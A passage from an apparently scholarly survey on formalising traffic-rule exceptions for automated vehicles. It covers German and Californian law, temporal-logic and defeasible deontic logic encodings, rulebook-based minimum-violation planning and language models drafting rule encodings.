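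The threshold mattered most when the excuse was weak. Agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting and had just seen someone jaywalk did the same in 4% of cases, compared with 39% without the threshold. So the tests can make an agent more willing to break a rule in a fire and less willing to break one for convenience. But a fire is an easy case, and the scores came from the model's own judgement. Each agent's threshold also depended on its personality and was lower for risk-takers, and it would be strange to set thresholds that way for a fleet of cars.

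Tolerance is a weaker basis than necessity for programming a car to cross a solid line. German authorities have discretion over whether to pursue a regulatory offence, so a human driver who crosses the line to pass a stopped van on an empty road may never be pursued, and many people would think that driver sensible. A company that programs the same manoeuvre into thousands of cars has decided in advance to break the rule, and its logs will record every instance.

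### What the law expects of an automated vehicle

In Germany, Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. If such a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It must then propose manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who may be many kilometres away, and supply the data needed to assess them. The supervisor decides whether to approve one. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it.

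Behind the van, the car would therefore stop, propose a crossing and wait. Legality is a hard constraint that the vehicle cannot relax by itself, but a supervisor can approve the crossing. This avoids the permanent standstill that Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car reached when both lane boundaries were hard constraints. Section 1e specifies who decides about the crossing but does not add an exception to sign 295, so the supervisor may still need a justification for approving it.

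The procedure is also too slow for emergencies, such as a load falling 10 metres ahead. For these, section 1e separately requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with protecting human life as its highest priority. Swerving across the line to avoid a crash would presumably fall under that requirement.

California leaves more of the decision to the manufacturer. Under its regulations for deploying driverless cars, as adopted in 2018, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local rules except when a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of its occupants or other road users. This exception fits the falling load well, but not the van if passing it only saves time. A manufacturer could argue that passing the van removes the hazard of a stationary car, which might be true on a fast road. The clause doesn't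 specify how much safer the departure must be. It also covers only the certification of the design and does not amend section 21460, so a car could satisfy the certificate and still commit a traffic offence.

### Why exceptions and common sense are hard to encode

The difficulties in encoding traffic law come from how the rules interact and from what people need to know to apply them. The rules themselves seem suited to encoding. In the Netherlands, for example, they are few and stable compared with tax or social security law, most have a clear "if… then" form, and they rarely refer to a driver's state of mind.

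Some exceptions to road rules are implicit. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids conduct that endangers or impedes traffic, or may do so. Because the act ranks above the detailed road rules, article 5 is an exception to all of them, and a driver who causes danger by following a detailed rule can be breaking the law. A driver can also violate article 5 by being too cautious. Californian police once stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it, which would have violated article 5 in the Netherlands.

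Rules can also conflict without any written order of priority. Under Dutch law, a police officer's order to stop on a junction overrides the usual ban on stopping there. But no written rule established whether ordinary right-of-way rules override the duty to give way to everyone when changing lanes or pulling out. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty to give way prevails. Software based on the legislation alone would not include that ruling.

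Common sense is harder still for a car. To apply the Australian exception, it has to distinguish a broken-down vehicle from the last vehicle in a queue. A human driver looks for hazard lights, an empty driver's seat or a clear road beyond the vehicle, and can usually tell the difference within seconds, whereas a camera detects a stationary vehicle in both cases. Past court decisions are of little use as training data, at least in the Netherlands, where they are too few and inconsistent to yield a reliable rule.

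A developer can avoid part of the problem by giving the car a policy that stays within the legal meaning of "necessary and reasonable" without covering all of it. For example, the car might cross only if the van has its hazard lights on, no vehicle is waiting in front of the van, and the opposite lane is visibly empty. The car will sometimes wait when it could lawfully cross, but it will seldom cross when it should not. Regulators, manufacturers and insurers could agree on policies like this as common standards.

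### Three ways to write the exception

After settling the conditions, the developer has to write them into a formula. Let c stand for "the car is across the line" and x for "all the conditions of the exception hold".

*Negating the exception.* In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, the recipe is to split a rule into an "if" part and a "then" part, find every exception, and add its negation to the "if" part. The German ban on passing on the right, for instance, applies only if the car is not in a diverging or acceleration lane, traffic is not dense, and the road is either outside a built-up area or a motorway. Lane markings were outside the scope of that work, but the same recipe gives:

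> always (¬x → ¬c)

This formula does not check anything while the exception holds, which affects how a developer should count violations. In recorded German and Chinese traffic, the researchers found that roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. These violations made up a negligible share of total driving time because a lane change takes only a moment. Unlawful line crossings would look similarly rare if an analyst divided them by total driving time.

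*Adding an alternative.* Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, leave the "if" part alone and extend the "then" part. Their example is a car at a red light with an ambulance or other priority vehicle behind it, which German law allows to cross the stop line to make room:

> always ((at a junction and facing a red light) → ((behind the stop line and stopped) or (priority vehicle behind and across the stop line)))

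Manas and Paschke tested this rule, and another about pedestrians on a crossing, on scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Public datasets contain few such cases, so they edited vehicle positions by hand. In one version of the red-light scene, the ego vehicle crossed the line to let the priority vehicle through, and the monitor accepted it. In the other, the ego vehicle didn't move and the priority vehicle drove into it, which they count as a violation. Checking took about 2.7 seconds per rule, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 37 metres. They suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or pedestrian is present.

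The formula as printed does not match that second verdict. A car that stays stopped behind the line makes the first alternative true, so it satisfies the rule even with an ambulance behind it. Joining the alternatives with "or" permits the car to cross but cannot require it to make way. To require that, the designer would have to switch off the duty to stop when a priority vehicle is behind the car and add a separate rule requiring the car to clear that vehicle's path.

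For a plain permission, the two methods are equivalent. Written as an alternative, the solid-line rule is:

> always (¬c or (x and c))

This is logically equivalent to the formula always (¬x → ¬c). The choice between them affects how easy the rule is to read and how a monitor counts violations, but not which drives comply.

*Writing a separate rule that overrides the ban.* The designer can also keep the ban and the exception apart:

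Under Rule 1, the car must stay on its side of the line. Under Rule 2, which takes priority over Rule 1, the car may cross if x is true.

This is closest to how legislators write, and each rule can correspond to one legal provision. A developer moving the car from Queensland to Germany would delete Rule 2 and keep the other rules. But ordinary temporal logic cannot express "takes priority". The designer needs either a defeasible logic, which is designed for rules that override one another, or a program that gathers all the overriding rules into one list of exceptions and inserts it into Rule 1. With the second option, Rule 1 ends up looking like the version with the negated condition.

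The program can use only priorities that someone has supplied. German law requires drivers to merge in turn where a lane ends, but it also gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way. The work on machine interpretability found these rules contradictory because the law does not make one an exception to the other.

### How far over, and for how long

All three encodings determine whether the car may be across the line at a given moment. They do not limit how far it goes or specify how it should return.

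| Encoding | While the exception holds | How far across | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated condition | Nothing to check | No limit | Due the moment x becomes false |
| Alternative outcome | Being across counts as compliance | No limit | Due the moment x becomes false |
| Overriding rule | Permission displaces the ban | No limit unless Rule 2 contains one | Due the moment Rule 2 stops applying |

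If x includes "a stopped van is ahead in the lane", x becomes false as the car draws level with the van. The car is still in the opposite lane, so the monitor reports a violation halfway through a lawful manoeuvre. If the designer loosens the condition to "a stopped van is within 50 metres", the car can stay in the opposite lane for most of another 50 metres after passing the van. Manas and Paschke's formula has the same gap. Under it, a car counts as across the stop line whenever its position is beyond the line, whether by half a metre or by the width of the junction.

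Legislators have already written suitable limits for other road users. Under Queensland's road rules, a pedestrian may cross a bicycle path only by the shortest safe route and may not stay on it longer than necessary to cross safely. A pedestrian who is already on a level crossing when a red light appears must finish crossing without delay. Similar wording for the car would require x to hold when the car leaves its lane, limit it to the shortest safe path round the van, and specify what it must do if x stops holding on the way.

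When an exception permits a car to cross a solid line, returning to its lane is a condition of that permission. Otherwise, the crossing is a violation, and returning becomes a reparational norm, a duty that arises because a rule was broken. The manoeuvre may be the same in both cases, but the record should show whether the crossing was permitted or a violation.

### How much clear road a crossing needs

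"Clear view" is the condition that a car can most easily turn into a number. Suppose that passing the van means driving 40 metres in the opposite lane at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second:

> time in the opposite lane = 40 / 8.33 = 4.8 s

An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, or about 67 metres in that time. To avoid meeting it before the ego vehicle is back in its lane, the ego vehicle has to see at least 40 + 67 = 107 metres of empty road when it starts to cross. In general, with d for the distance driven in the opposite lane:

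> clear view needed = d × (1 + oncoming speed / ego speed)

The 107 metres include no margin, since the two cars would meet just as the ego vehicle returned. To be back two seconds before they would meet, it needs another 44 metres, or about 151 in all. The figure also changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Time in the opposite lane | Clear view needed, without margin |
|---|---|---|
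| Ego vehicle at 30 km/h, oncoming car at 50 km/h | 4.8 s | 107 m |
| Oncoming car at 70 km/h | 4.8 s | 133 m |
| Ego vehicle starts from rest, accelerating at 1.5 m/s² to 30 km/h | 7.6 s | 145 m |
| Ego vehicle at only 15 km/h | 9.6 s | 173 m |
| Overtaking a bicycle at 16 km/h, gaining 40 m on it | 10.3 s | 229 m |

Driving slowly past the van lengthens the car's exposure to oncoming traffic, even though it may look careful. A car that has been waiting behind the van needs more clear road to pass than one that arrives when the road is already clear. Passing the bicycle takes the most room because the bicycle keeps moving, which helps explain why the British exception covers a bicycle only if it is travelling at 10 mph or less.

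The van often hides the road. A car that has stopped close behind it may have to edge out to see 145 metres ahead, and in Germany even edging over the line is a violation. Stopping further back gives the sensors a better angle. If they still cannot see far enough, the car has to treat the hidden stretch as occupied.

The German procedure also creates a delay between the proposal and the manoeuvre. If the supervisor takes five seconds to approve the crossing, an oncoming car at 50 km/h has moved 69 metres closer, so the vehicle has to check the road again just before it pulls out.

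## Writing road rules in defeasible deontic logic

Encoding a ban with exceptions requires a way to give one rule priority over another, which ordinary temporal logic lacks. Defeasible deontic logic is a logic of obligations and permissions in which stronger rules can override weaker ones. It also has an operator for duties that arise when another duty is broken. In principle, a developer can use it to write both the exception that lets a car cross a solid line and the duty to return if it crossed without an exception. In *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used the logic to encode Queensland's overtaking rules and assess simulated drives against them.

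### The parts of the logic

An encoding contains facts, which describe the situation ("the van is stationary"), three kinds of rules, and a superiority relation, which ranks conflicting rules. Another paper by the same group illustrates them with motorbikes that "edge filter", which means riding past slow traffic along the edge of the road (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

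| Part | Notation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | A → B | B always follows from A | Every motorbike is a vehicle |
| Defeasible rule | A ⇒ B | B follows from A unless a contrary rule prevents it | Motorbikes may edge filter |
| Defeater | A ⇝ B | A blocks the opposite of B but does not prove B | Without the right licence, the rule above no longer shows that a rider may edge filter |
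| Superiority | r₂ > r₁ | r₂ prevails if both rules apply and conflict | A rule for motorbikes prevails over a rule for all vehicles |

Priorities between rules are easy to reverse by mistake. The paper's own example ranks a rule that lets motorbikes edge filter above a rule that prohibits vehicles from doing so. This ranking implies that a motorbike can edge filter, but the paper concludes that the vehicle cannot.

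A rule's conclusion can also be that something is obligatory [O], forbidden [F] or permitted [P]. In this logic, "the car must not be across the line" and "the car is across the line" can both be true, and together they are a violation. This avoids the contradiction that came from equating "obligatory" with "always".

### How to prove a conclusion

A proof works like an argument with an opponent. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe the steps:

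1. Find a rule for the conclusion whose conditions all hold.
2. List every rule for the opposite conclusion.
3. For each of these, show either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger rule on the first side also applies.

The proof fails if even one opposing rule survives, and it can fail for both sides at once. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges emergency vehicles to enter. Both rules apply to an ambulance on a call. If nobody has ranked them, each blocks the other, and the logic proves neither the ban nor the duty.

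### Weak and strong permission

The ambulance may then enter the park or stay out, but only because the logic cannot prove a ban on either. Governatori and colleagues call this a weak permission. A strong permission exists only if the code explicitly grants it, usually as an exception to a ban.

Suppose that drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. The sign gives a strong permission. If the encoder writes that permission as an obligation to make a U-turn and ranks it above the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. Governatori and colleagues offer two better methods. One is a defeater, which blocks the ban without proving an obligation. The other is a permissive rule, which concludes the permission [P] directly, conflicts only with obligations, and can hold an ordered list of permissions.

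A weak permission and a strong one have the same immediate effect for a car that has crossed a solid line. In both cases no ban is in force, so there is no violation and no reparational norm applies. But a weak permission may exist only because the encoder forgot to set a priority. A monitor that records which kind of permission applied would help an auditor find such mistakes.

### From legal text to rules

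Bhuiyan and colleagues translate the road rules by hand. Their procedure comes down to six steps:

1. **Split the text.** Separate the main norm from its exceptions. Queensland's rule 141, which bans overtaking on the left with a list of exceptions, becomes one prohibition and seven permissions. Alternatives joined by "or" become separate rules.
2. **Identify the terms.** Turn each phrase into an atom, a statement that is true or false, such as `driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle`. Five sentence patterns keep the names uniform.
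3. **Label each norm.** "Must not" signals a prohibition. Words such as "means" signal a definition.
4. **Write the rules.** Put the conditions in the "if" part and the labelled act in the "then" part.
5. **Set the priorities.** Rank each exception above the ban that it qualifies.
6. **Link the atoms to data.** Connect each atom to an ontology, a structured vocabulary in which a program can look up facts about the vehicle and the road.

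The ontologies cover the car's behaviour and its surroundings, with 63 classes and 96 properties in total. A driving simulator fills them with new data every 0.05 seconds.

The published encoding of rule 141 contains a slip that shows why someone should check an encoding against the legal text. The law lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe. The encoding reuses an atom from a different exception, so it requires that the driver can pass safely *in a marked lane*. It would therefore forbid some lawful manoeuvres on roads without marked lanes.

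### One manoeuvre, two verdicts

Queensland's rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of any approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Bhuiyan and colleagues encode it in three lines, given here with shorter names:

> r140: ⇒ [F] overtake
>
> r140exc: clear view, can safely overtake ⇒ [P] overtake
>
> r140exc > r140

Rule r140 has no conditions, so the ban applies by default.

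*Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule and four others to a simulated car preparing to pass a long vehicle on its right. The long vehicle is turning right and displays a sign against overtaking it while it turns. At one instant, the facts include that the car can safely overtake but do not include that it has a clear view.

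To prove the ban, the program starts from r140, which applies. The only opposing rule is the exception, r140exc, which does not apply because one of its conditions is not met. The program therefore discards it and concludes that the car must not overtake, without using the priority between the two rules.

If we add the fact that the car has a clear view, both rules apply. Since r140exc is stronger, the program can prove the permission. It can no longer prove the ban, because r140exc opposes the ban and no stronger rule supports it.

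| | No clear view | Clear view |
|---|---|---|
| r140 | Applies | Applies, but r140exc overrides it |
| r140exc | Does not apply | Applies |
| Verdict | Forbidden | Permitted |

A missing fact counts against the exception. If the sensors report nothing about oncoming traffic, the ban stands, which is the safer default.

The program repeats this reasoning for every sample of data. In another simulated drive, an overtaking manoeuvre lasted 11.1 seconds and produced 222 samples. The car had permission in 221 of them. In the other sample, 5.9 seconds in, it failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, and the program classed the whole manoeuvre as illegal. As with a broken "always" rule, nothing the car did in the remaining 5.2 seconds could change that verdict.

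The verdict at 5.9 seconds also doesn't specify what the car should do. By then the car may be alongside the other vehicle, where "overtaking is forbidden" could mean braking and dropping back or getting past as quickly as possible, and the encoding doesn't rank these options.

### Who decides what a "clear view" is

In the logic, "clear view" is a statement that is either true or false. Its meaning comes from the queries used to decide which, and Bhuiyan and colleagues wrote 694 queries by hand for the overtaking rules. Some terms need only one lookup, while others combine several. To decide whether the car can safely overtake a vehicle in a marked lane, the program uses methods from traffic research to check whether the car is at a safe distance and can safely change lanes. For the van in the blocked lane, a developer could define a clear view as 151 metres of visible empty road, the distance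 calculated earlier with a two-second margin.

A definition can be testable and still be wrong. One atom states that a vehicle is on the centre of the road, and Bhuiyan and colleagues print its test:

> lane number ≥ (total lanes ÷ lane number, rounded down) and lane number < total lanes

On a three-lane road, a vehicle in lane 2 meets the test. On a two-lane road, no vehicle can meet it, because lane 1 fails the first half and lane 2 fails the second. Rule 141 lets drivers pass on the left of a vehicle that is signalling and making a U-turn from the centre of the road. With this test, that permission would never apply on a two-lane road.

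In this project, the researchers who wrote the queries decided what the terms mean. Westhofen and colleagues, whose paper is in the collection that Borges and colleagues edited, gave more of that work to lawyers. They worked with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise 111 German motorway rules in a different logic. The lawyers defined each term through simpler ones until they reached things that sensors could plausibly observe. The rules needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 could not be completely defined, about half of them because they are vague legal concepts, but those terms recur so often that only 62% of the rules could be completely formalised.

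Westhofen and colleagues wrote two versions of each rule that contains vague terms, one to detect certain compliance and one to detect certain violation. For example, German drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions, such as vehicles in a convoy or traffic that is just moving off. The compliance version excuses only convoys, while the violation version also excuses vehicles travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) or less. A car that follows too closely at 25 km/h outside a convoy therefore meets neither test.

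This third answer suits reparational norms well. Opening up the gap usually has little downside, so the car can do it even when the verdict is uncertain. But the car can wait for a firmer verdict before reporting a violation to an authority.

Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that under Australia's constitution, only the courts can interpret legislation authoritatively, not programmers or the lawyers they consult. The team therefore had no official encoding to compare its own with. Horner and colleagues add that a court interprets only the provisions that someone disputes before it.

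### "A, and failing that B"

The logic's compensation operator, written ⊗, puts duties in order. "A ⊗ B" means that A is obligatory and that, if someone violates A, B becomes obligatory until someone fulfils or violates it. Governatori and colleagues use a contract as an example:

> invoice ⇒ [O] pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest

A customer who misses both the deadline and the 5% interest payment, but then pays the full amount with 10% interest, has complied with this rule, though to a lower degree than someone who paid on time. If the encoder writes the same contract as three separate rules, the customer has broken two of them.

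A solid-line rule with a duty to return could look like this:

> line: solid line ⇒ [O] stay on own side ⊗ return to lane
>
> exc: solid line, exception conditions hold ⇒ [P] cross
>
> exc > line

| Situation | Is the ban in force? | Has the car violated it? | Does ⊗ create a duty to return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane, no exception | Yes | No | No |
| Across the line, exception holds | No | No | No |
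| Across the line, no exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The operator therefore has the trigger that a reparational norm needs. After a lawful crossing, the duty to return comes from the exception instead.

The new duty can conflict with other road rules. Under Queensland's rule 144, as Bhuiyan and colleagues encode it, a driver overtaking a vehicle in a line of traffic must not return to the lane until far enough past it. Suppose a car has unlawfully crossed into the oncoming lane to overtake a tractor and is level with the tractor's front wheels. The ⊗ rule obliges the car to return, and rule 144 forbids it. If nobody has ranked the two rules, the logic proves neither the obligation nor the prohibition, and the car has a weak permission to stay in the oncoming lane. If rule 144 is stronger, the duty to return applies only once the car is clear of the tractor.

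Taken literally, the encoding of rule 144 also forbids the car to drop back behind the tractor, because it has not got "far enough past". The car can abort only if the atom "is overtaking" becomes false once it starts to brake, so whoever writes the query for that atom is deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether the car may recover this way.

There is also a choice between ⊗ and two separate rules. With ⊗, a car that crosses and returns still counts as compliant to a lower degree. That gives a planner a useful order, from staying in the lane to crossing and returning to crossing and remaining there, although it doesn't measure how much worse each outcome is, as policy languages with numerical penalties can. But a driver who returns has still committed a traffic offence. For a monitor that reports violations, a separate rule is more accurate:

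> [O] stay on own side, across the line ⇒ [O] return to lane

The car then has the same duty to return, and the record still shows a violation.

### What the published road rules contain

Bhuiyan and colleagues describe the compensation operator as part of the logic, but none of the road rules they print imposes a duty that arises from a violation. The rules contain exceptions, and each is a prohibition or a permission, with priorities between them.

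A likely reason is that the legal text offers little of this kind to encode. In the Queensland Government's road rules, the section on speed limits forbids speeding and sets a maximum penalty of 40 penalty units, the unit in which the law calculates fines. Governatori and colleagues encode an Australian consumer credit law with a similar layout as a ban followed by ⊗ and the penalty. An encoder could treat speeding in the same way:

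> ⇒ [O] keep to the speed limit ⊗ pay the penalty

The duty to pay a speeding fine is a reparational norm, but it falls on whoever pays the fine, perhaps weeks later. The car itself needs to slow down, and it already has a duty to do so because the speed limit still applies. For more complicated recoveries, such as getting back across a line in traffic, the developer has to add duties that the legislation doesn't spell out.

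Court decisions come slightly closer. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 rules from German judgments on the solid white line. Under one of them, a driver who is still overtaking when a solid line begins must break off the manoeuvre if it can continue only in the other lane. This duty gets the driver out of a bad position, but it prevents a violation rather than repairing one, because the driver began overtaking lawfully and has not yet crossed a solid line.

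### Forty overtaking manoeuvres

To evaluate their system, Bhuiyan and colleagues designed eight overtaking scenarios in the simulator and five manoeuvres for each. Two were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and three were borderline. For example, if the system's threshold for a safe distance was 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres might be a clear case, and a gap of 9 or 11 metres might be a borderline one.

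The standard for comparison was the judgement of 32 licensed drivers, including eight driver trainers. They watched videos of the manoeuvres, judged whether each was legal, and gave a reason if they thought it was not. Six ordinary drivers and four trainers judged each manoeuvre, for a total of 400 judgements.

| | Judgements | Disagreements with the system | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or illegal, clear cases | 160 | 27 | 83% |
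| Legal or illegal, borderline cases | 240 | 95 | 60% |
| Reason for illegality, clear cases | 67 | 10 | 85% |
| Reason for illegality, borderline cases | 89 | 35 | 61% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues report similar averages for the legal verdicts, about 85% and 59%. They consider the results promising. They expected agreement near 50% on borderline cases because people should find those hard to decide.

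They attribute many of the disagreements to participants misunderstanding the rules. Some drivers, including trainers, called a manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, which can be lawful in Queensland. That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the comparison. If the people who provide the standard misunderstand the rules, their answers are poor evidence of whether the encoding is right.

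The borderline result could also come from an incorrect threshold, rather than a correct one that people find hard to judge. Suppose every driver thought that a safe gap was 15 metres. They would call both the 9-metre and the 11-metre gap unsafe, agreeing with the system at 9 metres but not at 11, so agreement would again be 50%. The clear cases would not reveal the mistake, since 1 metre is too close and 20 metres is enough under either threshold. Separate results for the two sides of each threshold would help distinguish the explanations, because drivers who are merely unsure should disagree with the system about equally often on both sides.

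The participants judged only whether each manoeuvre was legal and why. The experiment did not compare better and worse ways of continuing after a violation.

### Adding time and responsibility

The rules above apply to one instant and do not identify who is responsible. Chan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, add both time and responsibility to the logic and illustrate it with the UK Highway Code. They developed the system partly so that a vehicle could detect misbehaviour by its passengers. Their "directed" obligations specify who is in charge of an event, even if someone else carries it out. After an unlawful crossing, a directed obligation could make the operating company responsible for a return that the software carries out.

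The time intervals can have a start and no known end, so a vehicle can reason about something that is still going on, such as a van that has blocked the lane since 10:02. A duty to return could similarly start at the moment of the violation, but a designer would have to add a deadline.

*Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies related methods to vehicles that must comply with the law of more than one country. Its logic is based on argumentation theory, the study of how arguments attack and defend one another, and is meant to help designers with legal reasoning as they work.

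### Drafting rules with language models

Encoding law by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day and may burn out. They therefore used language models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to draft rules in defeasible deontic logic from 22 excerpts on complaint handling in an Australian telecommunications code.

The models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in every setting. In the best settings, they reproduced 36 of the 52 rules in an expert encoding. That figure slightly understates their performance, because the scoring penalised valid rules that the experts had left out.

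Horner and colleagues did not ask the models for priorities, because the excerpts contained few, but the exceptions in Queensland's road rules depend on them. The models gave different names to the same thing. For example, one provision let a supplier close a complaint if it had complied with certain other clauses. The models created an atom for that compliance but never used it when they encoded those clauses, so the permission could never apply. A reparational norm could fail in the same way. If the ban uses the atom "across the line" and the duty to return uses "crossed the marking", violating the ban will not trigger the duty.

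Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their German solid-line rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their four-stage prompt told the model to identify who does what, describe the scene, map it to logic and then write the code. With this prompt, the model got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 when it saw 19 worked examples instead. Only the code from the four-stage prompt captured that the driver in the rule about breaking off an overtake was already overtaking.

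Every method failed on a rule that crossing the solid line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking. That mistake could cause one breach to be counted as two. The model also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no time limit, because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators. It captured many exceptions but did not consistently rank conflicting rules. Newer models may well do better than those in either study, but someone still has to check the rule priorities and shared names they produce.

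### Disagreement, speed and perception

Even experts encode the same law differently. In an experiment described by Horner and colleagues, three experienced coders independently translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into this logic. At first, none of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, between 26% and 53% matched in meaning. Bhuiyan and colleagues address this problem with their five naming patterns and a shared method, which should help, but the experiment suggests that coders with the same vocabulary will still disagree about many rules. An explicit encoding at least lets a lawyer find the specific line they want to dispute.

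Speed is less of a problem for the logic than for the system around it. Governatori and colleagues show that the time needed to compute all conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the encoding, and the normative supervisor in the merchant game consulted a logic of duties at every step. But Bhuiyan and colleagues' overtaking system does not run in real time. They did not measure its performance, and they leave real-time operation to future work. The five rules for passing the long vehicle contain 38 atoms, many of which need several queries, and a car would have to evaluate them 20 times a second to keep up with the simulator.

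The simulator also supplies the position of every vehicle, whereas a real car must infer it from its sensors. Westhofen and colleagues describe an engineer who trains a perception system only on vehicles with wheels, while the lawyers' definition of a vehicle also includes those without. The car may then misapply the distance rule near vehicles that its software does not recognise. They propose tracing each term from its legal definition to the data behind the software, so that engineers can find such mismatches.

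A duty to return depends on perception in another way, because the car has to detect that it has crossed the line. If the paint is worn and the camera misses it, the atom "across the line" stays false, and the duty never takes effect.

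## Choosing among plans that all break a rule

Defeasible deontic logic can show that every plan open to a car breaks some rule, but it does not measure how badly. If a load falls off a lorry just ahead, the planner has to compare a swerve across the line with an impact at 20 km/h, and a wide swerve with a narrow one. Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy developed rulebooks for such comparisons in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

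### How a rulebook compares outcomes

A rulebook compares outcomes, which include the movements of the ego vehicle and everyone around it. Each rule is a function that gives an outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse breaches. The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority, though two rules can share a rank or have no defined order between them.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

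> for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

A plan that does worse than another on one rule can be preferred only if it does better on a more important rule. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares scores on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break ties. Researchers call the search for the best plan by this standard minimum-violation planning.

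A rulebook ranks every physically possible outcome, even if all of them are catastrophic. It can therefore still compare plans when every one breaks a rule, whereas a solver that treated the rules as hard constraints would find the problem infeasible and return no plan.

In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can avoid hitting an obstacle only by swerving across a double line. Swerving scores worse on the line rule but better on the collision rule, which ranks higher, so the car swerves.

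### Four ways past an obstacle

Priorities matter more when no option is a disaster. Censi and colleagues consider four plans for a car with an obstacle in its path and score them on four rules:

| Plan | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays blocked behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
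| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose that blockage is the most important rule, path length is the least important, and nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance. Plan b beats plan a despite being longer, because b is not blocked. Plan c beats plan d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But b and c can't be ranked against each other. They tie on blockage, the only rule above lane keeping and clearance. Plan b does worse on clearance and plan c does worse on lane keeping, so the planner may choose either.

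Ranking the two middle rules settles the matter:

| Priorities, highest first | Plans, best first |
|---|---|
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, length | b, c, d, a |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, length | c, d, b, a |

Censi and colleagues found the same contrast with the planner for nuTonomy's research car. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed a stationary vehicle too closely, but it crossed the lane boundary when the ranking was reversed.

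Plan a comes last in both orders because blockage is at the top, so a car with either rulebook would never wait behind a van if it could get past. In Germany, where the traffic code has no exception for obstacles, a developer would have to put lane keeping above blockage. The car would then squeeze past if it could and otherwise wait. In Great Britain, a crossing that meets the exception's conditions breaks no rule, so its lane-keeping score should be zero. Developers should therefore account for exceptions in the score and use priorities only to rank real violations.

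### How the choice of score changes behaviour

For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues describe three possible scores: whether the car ever exceeded the limit, how long it did so, and that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose that a car has two ways to finish overtaking:

| Score | 50 km/h for 6 s | 65 km/h for 2 s | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | Tie |
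| Seconds above the limit | 6 | 2 | The faster one |
| Seconds × largest excess | 30 | 40 | The slower one |

With the second score, a speeding car gets back under the limit as soon as possible, but its speed in the meantime doesn't matter.

One proposed measure of how badly a plan breaks the rule against hitting people is the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the impact speed cuts that energy to a quarter. With a yes-or-no score, all plans would tie once a collision was unavoidable, and a lower-ranked rule about passenger comfort could then count against braking hard.

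Scores can also combine the moments of a drive in different ways. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) scores clearance from a pedestrian by the worst moment, and lane keeping by the root mean square of the distance over the boundary across the whole drive. Staying over the boundary for twice as long raises the lane-keeping score by a factor of about 1.4, while going twice as far over doubles it. Returning sooner always lowers the score, but a long, shallow crossing scores lower than a short, wide one.

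A small error in a scoring formula can reverse its meaning. As printed, the paper's formula for smooth driving subtracts the car's acceleration from the limit instead of subtracting the limit from the acceleration, so it counts gentle driving as a violation but not harsh driving.

### Relaxing the least important rules first

Xiao and colleagues use priorities to control a simulated car with realistic steering and acceleration. They sort the rules into classes of equal importance and rank the classes. The algorithm then works as follows:

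1. Look for a drive that satisfies every rule and stays within the car's physical limits.
2. If there is none, relax the least important class. The car may now break those rules, but each breach adds to the cost that the algorithm minimises.
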